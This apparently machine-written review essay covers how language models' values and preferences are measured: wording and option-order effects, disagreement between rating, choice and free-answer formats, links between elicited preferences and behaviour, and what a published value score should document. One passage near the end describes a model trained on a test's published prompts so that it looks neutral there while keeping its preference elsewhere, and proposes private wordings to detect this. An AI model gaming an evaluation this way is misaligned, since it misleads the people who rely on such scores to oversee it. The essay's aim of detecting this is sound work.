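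On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles for 100 templates with the compute of two ordinary tests. Maia Polo and colleagues report that it needed the equivalent of two to four tests across their three benchmarks. When they ran all 100 templates on 15 open models, scores averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects changed relatively little, but within a single subject the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points. Mazeika and colleagues' correlations may similarly hide variation in the individual results behind a stable overall figure.

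PromptEval would have to be adapted to measure preferences. A preference question has no correct answer, so researchers would have to define a different outcome, such as whether the model picks the larger number. The simplest version of the formula also assumes that a template helps or hurts equally on every question. Blumer and colleagues found that wordings strengthen some preferences and weaken others, so a version for preferences would need a separate wording effect for each kind of preference.

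Later studies have often collected all the answers instead, using cheap models. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) scored the quality of 2,780 journal articles using 1.7 million queries to Google's Gemma 3 27B, with 58 similar prompts. The best prompts for Gemma were almost the opposite of the best for ChatGPT 4o-mini. Averaging over equivalent prompts worked well for every model.

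Prompt wording can also affect comparisons between models. In an experiment by Maia Polo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of four similar models under 100 different instructions, and 36 percent of the instructions changed the ranking of the four. A ranking of models' values based on one wording could change just as easily under another, even if every model answered the same question.

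### Which wordings count as the same question

Every distribution describes a particular set of wordings, and researchers have no agreed way to choose that set. Maia Polo and colleagues list this choice as an open question. FormatSpread generates its variants from a grammar, while Blumer and colleagues accepted a language model's paraphrases. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) requires a rewording to be true in the same circumstances as the original. It replaces words with synonyms and changes the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

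That rule suits a factual test, because the correct answer stays the same, but it is less helpful for preferences. The labels "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", for example, express different attitudes, which may legitimately affect a choice. Conversely, "Which would you put first?" passed as a paraphrase of "Which do you prefer?", although a reasonable person could also take it as an instruction to sort.

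Researchers could test whether two wordings are equivalent by giving both to people. If people also answer them differently, the wordings probably differ in meaning, and a model that distinguishes them is not being erratic. If people answer both the same way and the model does not, the difference is better evidence that the model's preference is unstable. Surveying people would cost more than automatic paraphrasing, but researchers could limit it to the wordings that change the result most.

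If 40 of 50 wordings are slight variations on one sentence, the average mostly reflects that sentence, and the error formula wrongly treats the 40 as independent. For their judging experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues generated 10,000 variations with ChatGPT and deleted those that were too similar, leaving 100. This made the set more varied, but it also gave rarely used phrases as much weight as common ones.

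The weights given to prompt variants can reverse a result. Suppose a model picks X over Y 60 percent of the time in formal wordings and 30 percent of the time in casual ones. If the test contains equal numbers of both, the average is 45 percent and the model seems to prefer Y. If 90 percent of real users write formally, the average weighted by usage is 57 percent and the model seems to prefer X.

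The right weights depend on the purpose. To predict what most users will receive, a publisher should weight the wordings by how often people use them. To find out whether some users could receive a biased answer, it should look at the most extreme results, including those from rare wordings. Equal weights are easy to calculate but don't reflect how any actual group of users words its prompts.

Outsiders can't easily obtain usage weights because the companies that run the chatbots hold most of the records. Real requests also differ from test questions in more than phrasing. Parents who want help with a baby's name may mention a surname, a family tradition or a name they have already rejected, and few will offer two options labelled A and B. Until researchers have better data on real requests, they can publish separate results for formal, casual and other kinds of wording so that readers can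 apply their own weights.

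## Whether ratings, choices and free answers give the same profile

Some studies have a model rate statements, choose between actions and write advice, then average the results into one value profile. That average describes the model only if all three formats measure the same thing.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, tested this assumption by giving models the same situations in each format. They took 5,144 situations from four existing collections: 3,000 dilemmas about AI policy and deployment, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and 104 longer social situations. The social situations come with five ready-made responses each, and the others with two. For each situation, a model

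- rates every ready-made response on its own, using one of six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me"
- chooses between the responses in pairs, in both orders
- writes a short answer about what should be done and why, without seeing the responses.

The researchers then scored the ready-made responses and the models' own answers on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, conformity, benevolence, self-direction and power. A model's rating profile reflects the values in the responses it rates highly, its choice profile reflects the values in the responses it picks, and its free-answer profile reflects the values in the answers it writes.

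The study covers 35 configurations of open-weight models, each a model with fixed settings. Twenty were trained as assistants, and the other 15 were base models, which lack that training. Each configuration received almost 28,000 requests at temperature 0.

### One situation, three results

The formats can give different results for the same model. In one of the social situations, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating, 4.5 out of 6, to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When choosing between pairs of responses, it picked a different one in all eight comparisons that included it, against four alternatives in both orders. Its free answer recommended consulting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources to regain control.

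Chetvergov and colleagues treat ratings, choices and free answers as answers to different questions, and their prompts support that view. The rating prompt asks how similar a response is to the model's own thoughts, the choice prompt asks which response is closer to what the model would do or endorse, and the free-answer prompt asks what should be done. A person could identify most with the idea of personal growth and still recommend a lawyer. Because the wording changes along with the format, the test can't show which of them caused a disagreement between the results.

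The model's overall profiles also differ by format. Stimulation and benevolence rank highest in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free answers. However, the choice profile is based on only the 53 percent of choice requests that produced a readable answer.

### How well ratings predict choices

To compare ratings with choices directly, the researchers gave each pair a score of 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other one and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They averaged the scores within each collection, averaged those four results and subtracted 0.5, the score expected by chance.

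They could calculate this effect for 17 configurations, and ten of these met all the conditions for reporting it as a finding. The median effect among the ten was 0.228, which corresponds to an average score of about 73 percent. Ties pull this figure towards 50 percent. If 30 percent of pairs had tied ratings, for example, the model would have chosen the higher-rated response in about 83 percent of the remaining pairs.

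The other seven configurations also had effects that were positive in every collection and statistically significant. They therefore did not contradict their ratings, and must have failed because they gave too few readable answers. The ten successes are less independent than they look, because seven come from two model families, Alibaba's Qwen and IBM's Granite.

The median rank correlation between profiles was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. With only ten values to rank, a single model's correlation must reach about 0.65 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The lower two medians are therefore weak evidence about any one model, although the correlation between choices and free answers was positive in all 23 configurations that had both.

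The researchers also gave the models a standard 40-item values questionnaire that shares no items with the situations. The profiles from the questionnaire had almost no correlation with the free-answer profiles (median 0.04). The table shows where some of the values rank in each format, averaged over the 14 to 34 available configurations.

| Value | Questionnaire | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
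|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Depending on the format, a publisher could report that these models care most about self-direction, conformity or benevolence. The low rank of power is one of the few results that would stay the same if the format changed.

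Ratings and choices may agree more closely partly because of the scoring. Both profiles use the same value scores for the same ready-made responses, so a scoring error affects both in the same way. Free answers are new texts with their own scoring errors, which would lower their correlation with the other formats even if the model's preferences were the same in all three.

### The problem of scoring free answers

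Chetvergov and colleagues scored the free answers with five automated methods, which often gave different results. Their main method uses a model called ValueLlama to classify whether a text supports or opposes each value. It detected no values in 47 percent of the answers, and its leading value matched that of a simpler method, which classifies the text sentence by sentence, in only 31 percent of cases. Another method, FULCRA, detected several values in almost every answer, but its top two scores were usually nearly tied.

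Some texts can be read in more than one way. An answer that warns against breaking the law because of the risk of arrest could express conformity or security, and different methods classified such answers differently. The simpler classifiers also record only whether a value is present, so they can count an argument against seeking power as evidence of valuing power.

As a check, three people labelled 200 of the answers, and they agreed only moderately with one another. The researchers then calculated how often each scorer rated a value that most of the annotators had found in a text higher than one they had not. Chance would give 50 percent. FULCRA reached 89 percent on the 91 answers for which it had results, and ValueLlama reached 59 percent on all 200. ValueLlama is designed to judge whether a text supports or opposes a value rather than whether the value is present, which explains some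 of the gap. But the correlations of 0.43 and 0.50 still depend on ValueLlama, which matched the annotators least well.

In a separate test that avoids text scoring, each model chose between its own free answer and the ready-made responses, in both orders. A comparison counts as 1 if the model picks its own answer both times, −1 if it picks the ready-made one both times, and 0 if its choice changes with the order. The median for the 17 eligible configurations was 0.79. A model would average 0.79 if, for example, it picked its own answer in 85 percent of comparisons and the ready-made one in 6 percent, and its choice changed with the order in the other 9 percent.

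This is the strongest link between formats in the study, but it may not reflect the model's values. A model could prefer its own answer because it is more detailed or written in a familiar style. Adding free answers from other models to the comparison would help separate these explanations.

### Missing answers and the conditions for a claim

Chetvergov and colleagues leave a result missing instead of entering a zero when software cannot read an answer or a scorer finds no value expressed in it. Suppose a model's free answers strongly support security in 50 of 100 situations, scoring 1 each time, and the scorer finds nothing in the other 50. The average over the scored answers is 1. Entering zeros for the other 50 would lower the average to 0.5, and the model would look half as committed to security because of a limitation in the software.

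The rule matters most for the base models, many of which never produced a rating in the required form. Scoring their missing ratings as zero would make them look inconsistent, when they had only failed to follow the instructions. One assistant model, Ministral 3 14B Instruct, answered every rating request and every free question but gave no readable choices. A model whose choice changes with the order of the options still receives a zero, because that result was observed rather than missing.

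Leaving answers out has a cost too. If a scorer recognises values mainly in emphatic answers, the remaining data will exaggerate how strongly the model expresses them. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore report the share of usable answers with each result, and set conditions before they make a claim that connects two formats:

- Every collection must have at least 80 percent valid results and at least 80 situations.
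- The average effect must be positive and statistically significant after correction for the number of configurations.
- The effect must be positive in at least three of the four collections.
- Leaving out any one collection must not reverse the result.

The researchers set these thresholds before looking at the responses, so they could not choose a rule that favoured a particular result. If ratings predict choices well enough to pass, they conclude only that ratings predict choices, not that the model's free answers express the same values.

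No configuration met the conditions for a shared value profile in any pair of formats, mostly because of the scorer's limitations. The highest share of free answers with a usable value score was 78 percent, which was too low for any model to pass with free answers. The available data weakly suggest some similarity between ratings and free answers. In all 18 configurations with enough data for an estimate, the rating and free-answer profiles for the same situation were slightly more alike than profiles from randomly paired situations.

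### General principles and specific cases

The models in STONIC rated and chose between responses to concrete situations. A model might be less consistent if one of the questions is about a general principle. *Alignment Revisited* tested this in June 2025 with 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and several concrete scenarios for each. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one matching scenario, a self-driving car must either hit five pedestrians or swerve into somebody else.

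The study measures the gap as

D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle in the general questions)|.

If a model endorses a principle in 90 percent of the general questions and follows it in 50 percent of the scenarios, D is 0.4. The average D was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to an average of 84 percent of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

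Random variation accounts for some of the gap. A model with an even chance of following either principle, asked ten questions of each kind, would have an average D of about 0.18 without any real inconsistency. The study also uses a second measure, KL divergence, to conclude that scenarios change GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more than Gemini's. But KL divergence is calculated from the same choice rates, so it provides no separate information about reasoning. It gives more weight to changes that start near 0 or 100 percent, so a fall from 90 to 50 percent counts for more than a fall from 70 to 30.

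A bigger problem is that some question pairs compare a belief about people with a preference. One general question asks whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose a partner. The paired scenario tells the model that it is Peter or Kate and asks which of two people it likes. A model could believe that most people care more about looks and still choose the higher earner when answering as Kate. In the blog review *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, lydianottingham also objects to the role-play and to treating a choice of pronoun for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias.

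In the car scenario, GPT-4.1 swerved when one other person would die but not when two would. Both choices are compatible with agreeing that one life may be sacrificed to save five. The average gap of about 0.36 therefore includes real inconsistency, random variation and sensible responses to new facts, in unknown proportions. *Mind the Gap* found that allowing neutral answers can also raise or lower the measured agreement between stated and revealed preferences.

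### From elicited values to behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as the one about the museum fire, and found that more capable models named the option with the highest utility more often. The largest did so over 60 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

How impressive 60 percent is depends on the number of options, since it would be far above chance with 20 paintings but close to chance with two. The measure is strict, because naming the second-best option counts as a failure. But a famous painting is likely to win the paired comparisons and also to be the first one named in a free answer, so the two methods could agree even if the model uses nothing like a utility.

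In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), models scored 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends asked the model to settle a disagreement by picking one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had scored higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's score and how often the model picked it.

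Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of random numbers only reduced the correlation to 0.53, because the model often decided what the number meant after seeing it. A coin-flipping tool reduced it to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

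These results show that ratings can predict behaviour in a different task, even when the user has asked the model to ignore its preferences. It is less clear what the ratings measure, because they correlate strongly with the model's judgements of what would be good for the user. The biased picks may therefore partly be an attempt to help.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found no such effect on the quality of written work. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking.

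Judges who could not see the outcomes preferred the work written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time (interval 48.7 to 53.6 percent). Work written under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so quality could clearly change. Attaching a harmful cause reduced quality, and those texts won 40.5 percent of comparisons against texts with no stated cause.

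This is good evidence that a high utility does not work as a reward, at least for these outcomes. But in three of the four groups, both options saved lives and differed only in the religion, nationality or species of those saved. A model could prefer one option and still consider the other well worth an effort. A harder test of the null result would compare outcomes the model wants with outcomes it would rather prevent.

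In the UK AI Security Institute's *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance, according to Zhou and Ackerman. Across these studies, elicited preferences predict later behavior best when the later task also involves selecting or recommending something, and worst when the preferred outcome is only a consequence of unrelated work.

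Even a later choice may follow different priorities when several goals compete. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from dedicated questions and again from strategic games. One parameter, apparently the weight on environmental outcomes, was high for every model in the questions but substantially lower in the games. According to the study, models with different preferences can also make the same move when it serves their goals, so matching behaviour does not prove matching values.

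### One profile or several

These results may mean that models have no single profile to report. On this interpretation, a model learns to rate statements, settle dilemmas and give advice, and its priorities need not be the same in each. Two findings support this. Questionnaires and free answers gave unrelated profiles, and high utilities did not lead to better written work.

Alternatively, a model may have one set of priorities that each instrument captures only partly. Ratings and choices agree fairly well, and GPT-5.5's scores predict picks that should have been random. Wang and colleagues, who required models to perform the tasks they chose, also found stable preferences, such as for technical work over real-estate work. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

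Measurement error could explain much of the remaining disagreement. A standard formula in psychological testing relates an observed correlation to the true one:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not error. If the rating profiles had a reliability of 0.8 and the free-answer profiles 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.43 would imply a true correlation of about 0.68. Researchers could estimate the reliabilities by splitting the situations in half and comparing a model's profiles from the two halves. If the free-answer profiles from the two halves barely correlate, a low correlation between free answers and ratings is weak evidence about whether the model has one profile.

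The evidence so far fits neither interpretation completely. The rankings from ratings and choices seem to match to a good extent, but the results for free answers depend too much on the scorer to settle the question. STONIC's panel is also a limited guide to the chatbots most people use. Its models have at most about 35 billion parameters, several date from 2024, and none comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Each model answered each request only once, and the required answer formats excluded most of the base models. More capable models might be more consistent across formats, but that prediction needs to be tested.

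If models have no single profile, a combined score has no clear meaning, and only separate scores for each format would be accurate. For example, self-direction ranks fifth in the ratings and free answers but first in the choices. Its average rank of 3.7 matches none of these ranks, and a publisher could change the average by adding another questionnaire.

If one profile underlies the formats, combining them could reduce error, as averaging over wordings does. A simple average would be a poor way to do this, because it gives free answers graded by an unreliable text scorer as much weight as direct choices. The publisher would need to estimate how reliable each format is, check that the formats don't share errors, and test whether the combined score predicts new behaviour better than the best single format.

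Agreement between versions of a combined score is not enough to show that the text scorers are accurate. Chetvergov and colleagues calculated an exploratory consistency score for 17 configurations, based on how well ratings matched choices and how similar the value profiles were. Replacing the text scorer hardly changed the ranking of the models (correlations of 0.966 to 0.988), although the scorers often scored individual answers differently. Every version used the same rating and choice data, which kept the ranking stable regardless of how accurately the scorers rated the text.

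## What should accompany a published value score

Readers can interpret a value score only if they know how the publisher obtained it. Several groups of researchers have proposed standard documents for recording such details about AI models. They designed these documents for tests of ability and safety, so a publisher of value scores can reuse many of the fields but has to add others.

### Four documentation formats

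The oldest of these documents is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model should come with a one- to two-page record. Its nine sections cover the model's details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The details include the version, the date and the developer, partly so that readers can spot conflicts of interest. The section on intended use also lists unsuitable uses.

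Mitchell and colleagues were concerned that averages hide failures, so they wanted model cards to break results down by group, such as sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups. They illustrated the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men.

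In a value test, option order and wording can take the place of those groups. The running example's 70 percent is an average of 90 percent in one order and 50 percent in the other. A preference that holds on average in each order and in each wording could still reverse in one combination of order and wording.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) argues that model cards predate today's general-purpose models, whose scores can vary considerably with the prompt. An EvalCard links each ability to a benchmark, a metric, a score and a prompting method. It also lists the languages and types of input and output tested, safety results, and any risk assessments by outsiders.

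When Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in cards for three existing models, much of the information was missing. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not determine the metric or the prompting method behind the benchmark scores. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, had reported safety as one average over six data sets, so readers could not tell how the model performed on toxicity or bias. Similarly, when a value profile is averaged over several question formats, readers cannot tell what the results were for each format.

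Despite the similar name, Reuel, Chim and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards* (2026) does not ask developers to fill in new forms, but presents a public website that collects results from existing sources. The site checks whether a result includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how many of 28 descriptive fields are filled in, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources agree. It also files each score under a benchmark, a split (a part of that benchmark) and a metric.

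Many slant scores also depend on a second model that grades the answers. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions about this "LLM as judge" (LLJ). To answer them, researchers record the grader's version, the date they accessed it, the full prompt and how they calculate the final score. They also state what counts as desirable behaviour, what the criteria miss and whose values the criteria embed.

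Those last questions matter most for political tests. Anthropic and OpenAI would answer the first differently, because Anthropic's measure rewards equal help for opposing requests and OpenAI's penalises faults in single responses. Chehbouni and colleagues also note that researchers often check graders for position bias, but informally and without consistent documentation.

### How complete public reports are

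Reuel and colleagues applied their checks to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9 percent. The median benchmark had entries for about three of the 28 descriptive fields (10.7 percent).

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs. Scores from different organisations could be compared in 181 cases, and in 94 of those they differed by more than 5 percentage points.

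Developers' reports were the least complete. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' entries included an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings, and the developers' entries included none. Developers may have published the settings elsewhere, because the website takes its data from leaderboards, conversion software and volunteers, who may not copy every detail from a developer's documents.

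The audit covers benchmarks in general. For most results, its check on settings requires only the temperature and the maximum answer length, so a value score could pass while omitting more important information. GPT-4o's utilities barely changed with temperature, but option order, wording and the inclusion of a neutral option have all changed value scores considerably.

### Fields that value scores need

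The table lists information that readers of a value score need and the closest field in the four formats.

| Information | Why readers need it | Closest existing field |
|---|---|---|
| Results by option order | To see the position effect | Reliability tests of the grader (LLJ Cards) |
| Neutral answers | To know whether the model could decline to take a side, and how often it did | A marker for an "unknown" level (Evaluation Cards) |
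| Refusals and unreadable answers | To know how much data is missing and how the publisher counted it | None |
| Set of wordings | To see how far the result depends on one phrasing | Prompting method (EvalCards) |
| Meaning of zero, or of 50 percent | To know what the score compares the model with | Minimum and maximum score (Evaluation Cards) |
| Direction of the scale | To know which side a high score favours | "Lower is better", yes or no (Evaluation Cards) |

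A publisher could fit some of this into the current Evaluation Cards format. Answers with X listed first and answers with X listed second could be two splits of one question, and each wording could be a further split. The format also accepts free-form details, but the website cannot flag a missing entry if it has no field for it. Chetvergov and colleagues already link every result in their study to its prompt, option order and share of valid answers.

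Other parts of Evaluation Cards suit value scores badly. Every metric needs an entry for whether a lower score is better, which has no correct answer for a position on a left–right axis. The plain-language view may then reduce the metric to a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher". The warning about disagreement between sources uses a fixed threshold of 5 percentage points and does not account for sampling error. In the running example, with twenty answers per run, chance alone would make two runs differ by more than 5 points over half the time.

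Evaluation Cards also have a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that researchers publish before a test, which makes it harder to choose wordings after seeing the results. Another field shows whether a newer version has replaced the model, which would have helped readers of the GPT-4o exchange rates. Both fields were empty throughout Reuel and colleagues' data.

### Current practice in system cards

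Laboratories could include these details in their system cards. Anthropic's 2026 cards cover both preferences and political balance, but in separate parts. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview has about nine pages on the model's preferences, covering which tasks it prefers and how it weighs measures for its own welfare against the values it learned in training. The card also includes outside assessments by the non-profit Eleos AI Research and by a clinical psychiatrist.

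According to *Task Preferences*, a set of third-party notes on that card, Anthropic had the model choose between pairs of synthetic tasks and reported how closely its preferences correlated with task properties such as difficulty. Correlations show what kind of tasks a model tends to prefer, but not how strongly it prefers them.

Some results appear in the cards' summaries only as verbal comparisons. The summary of Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as more willing than earlier ones to trade helpfulness for changes that benefit its welfare. In the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic writes that the model is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. That sentence gives no rate or interval. It would be true whether the rate had risen from 10 to 40 percent or from 60 to 90 percent, and readers might judge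 those two models very differently.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on political bias and even-handedness, while OpenAI published its political bias score for the GPT-5 models in a separate article. The *System Card* opens with a dated list of changes, one of which corrects a benchmark score from 70.7 to 70.6 percent. Publishers of value scores could easily include a similar list.

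News coverage can repeat a laboratory's scores without its warnings. The news site AINews reported Anthropic's caution that its November 2025 even-handedness scores were not a perfectly controlled comparison between companies. A sentence in Fortune gave five of the scores and described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly on par with Gemini and Grok and higher than GPT-5. It did not mention that Anthropic had tested GPT-5 without a system prompt.

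### A specimen report

The following report is invented. It continues the running example, with X as $1 million for a town's library and Y as the same sum for police patrols.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version of 1 September 2026, still current |
| Tester and date | A university team with no funding from the developer, 10–12 September 2026 |
| Settings | Developer's API, no system prompt, temperature 1, reasoning off |
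| Exact prompt (first of 20) | "Which outcome would you prefer? A: A town spends $1 million on its library. B: A town spends $1 million on police patrols. Answer with A or B only." |
| Sample | 20 wordings with 100 answers each, 50 in each order |
| Average for the library | 70%, with a 95% interval from 63 to 77% |
| Results by order | Library first: 90% (900 of 1,000). Library second: 50% (500 of 1,000) |
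| Spread over wordings | 42 to 93%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Two wordings were below 50%, neither clearly |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | None |
| With "no preference" allowed (2,000 further answers) | No preference 58%, library 32%, patrols 8%, refusals 2% |
| Meaning of 50% | An even split between the two outcomes, not the view of an average voter |
| Claimed | When it has to choose, this version picks the library more often than the patrols, averaged over both orders. |
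| Not claimed | The result does not show how much the model values either outcome or what it would advise a real town. |
| Data | All wordings and all 4,000 answers are public |

The interval treats each wording as one data point. Pooling the 2,000 answers would have given 68 to 72 percent.

A newspaper given only the 70 percent figure could have run the headline "AI would rather fund libraries than police". The model probably does lean towards the library, since when it could decline to choose, it picked the library in 80 percent of the answers that took a side. But most of its answers in that format gave no preference, and in the forced choice the preference disappeared when the library was listed second. The headline also generalizes from one version of one model to AI as a whole.

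A report on 500 outcomes would have too many pairs to repeat this table for each one, so it could describe the model, settings, wordings and claims once, print an interval beside each rank, and put the results for individual pairs in a data file.

### Short scores and full reports

The blogger thezvi reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the card for Claude Opus 4.7 has 232 pages, and in *GPT 5.5* calls OpenAI's shorter card for GPT 5.5 "stingy" by comparison. Specialists may want hundreds of pages, but the policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions and had little time to piece together technical details.

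These reports also take time to write. LLJ Cards alone have 45 questions, and Reuel and colleagues note that developers have seldom adopted documentation that requires them to fill in forms. A small team might give up or copy generic answers from an earlier report. Software could fill in most of the specimen, because the settings, prompts and counts are already in the test's records. The main added expense is collecting answers for the other wordings and the neutral option.

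Publishing the exact prompts creates a different risk, because a developer could train a model on them. The model might then split evenly on those prompts and keep its old preference everywhere else. Training for a general property is more legitimate. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired responses, to train character traits related to political even-handedness. If this training changes how Claude answers users in general, its score should improve.

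New wordings can help outsiders tell a general change in a model's preferences from training on the test. Suppose a tester publishes 20 wordings and keeps another 20 private. If a later model picks the library 50 percent of the time in the public wordings and 70 percent in the private ones, it has probably adapted to the public test. With a standard deviation of 14 points between wordings, chance could explain a gap of up to about 9 points, and this gap is 20.

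Outsiders cannot check whether private wordings favour one side. A tester can solve most of this problem by publishing the wordings after the test and writing new ones for the next model. But successive models would then be tested with different wordings, so small differences between their scores would mean little.

The best argument for a short score is that many readers only want to compare models. A school that needs a chatbot will not study a histogram for each candidate, and one number on a common scale could at least help it avoid an extreme model. A detailed report on a single model would be less useful to the school if nobody had tested the alternatives the same way.

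However, short scores are comparable only if the tests behind them match. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, and its questions have correct answers. Even so, the published scores that Reuel and colleagues collected for one model, QwQ-32B, ranged from 12.0 to 76.4 percent. Of the 172 models with MMLU-Pro results from more than one source, 82 had scores more than 5 points apart. Errors of this size may be harder to notice in a value score, which can look plausible when it is wrong, than in a knowledge score, where 12 percent looks suspicious for a capable model.

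Layered reports can serve both groups of readers. Reuel and colleagues' website opens with a plain-language summary, and readers can switch to a research view of the same records. If the prompt settings are missing, the research view lists the empty fields, while the summary includes one sentence explaining that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model.

The specimen's first layer could be a short statement: "When it had to choose, Model M (September 2026) picked the library in 70 percent of answers. This figure ranged from 42 to 93 percent across 20 wordings. When it could decline to choose, it declined in 58 percent of answers." The table would be the second layer and the data file the third.

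Even if an editor cut that statement down to "70 percent", a reader who doubted the figure could check it against the table, and another team could use the data to recalculate the average with different weights for the wordings.

It is still unclear how well readers understand such reports. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees liked the website, but the team has not yet tested its usability systematically. Dhar and colleagues suggest comparing concise and detailed versions to see whether readers can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims. A researcher could do this with the specimen by showing some people only the 70 percent figure, others the short statement and others the full table. The researcher could then ask each group whether the model usually takes a side when it can decline.
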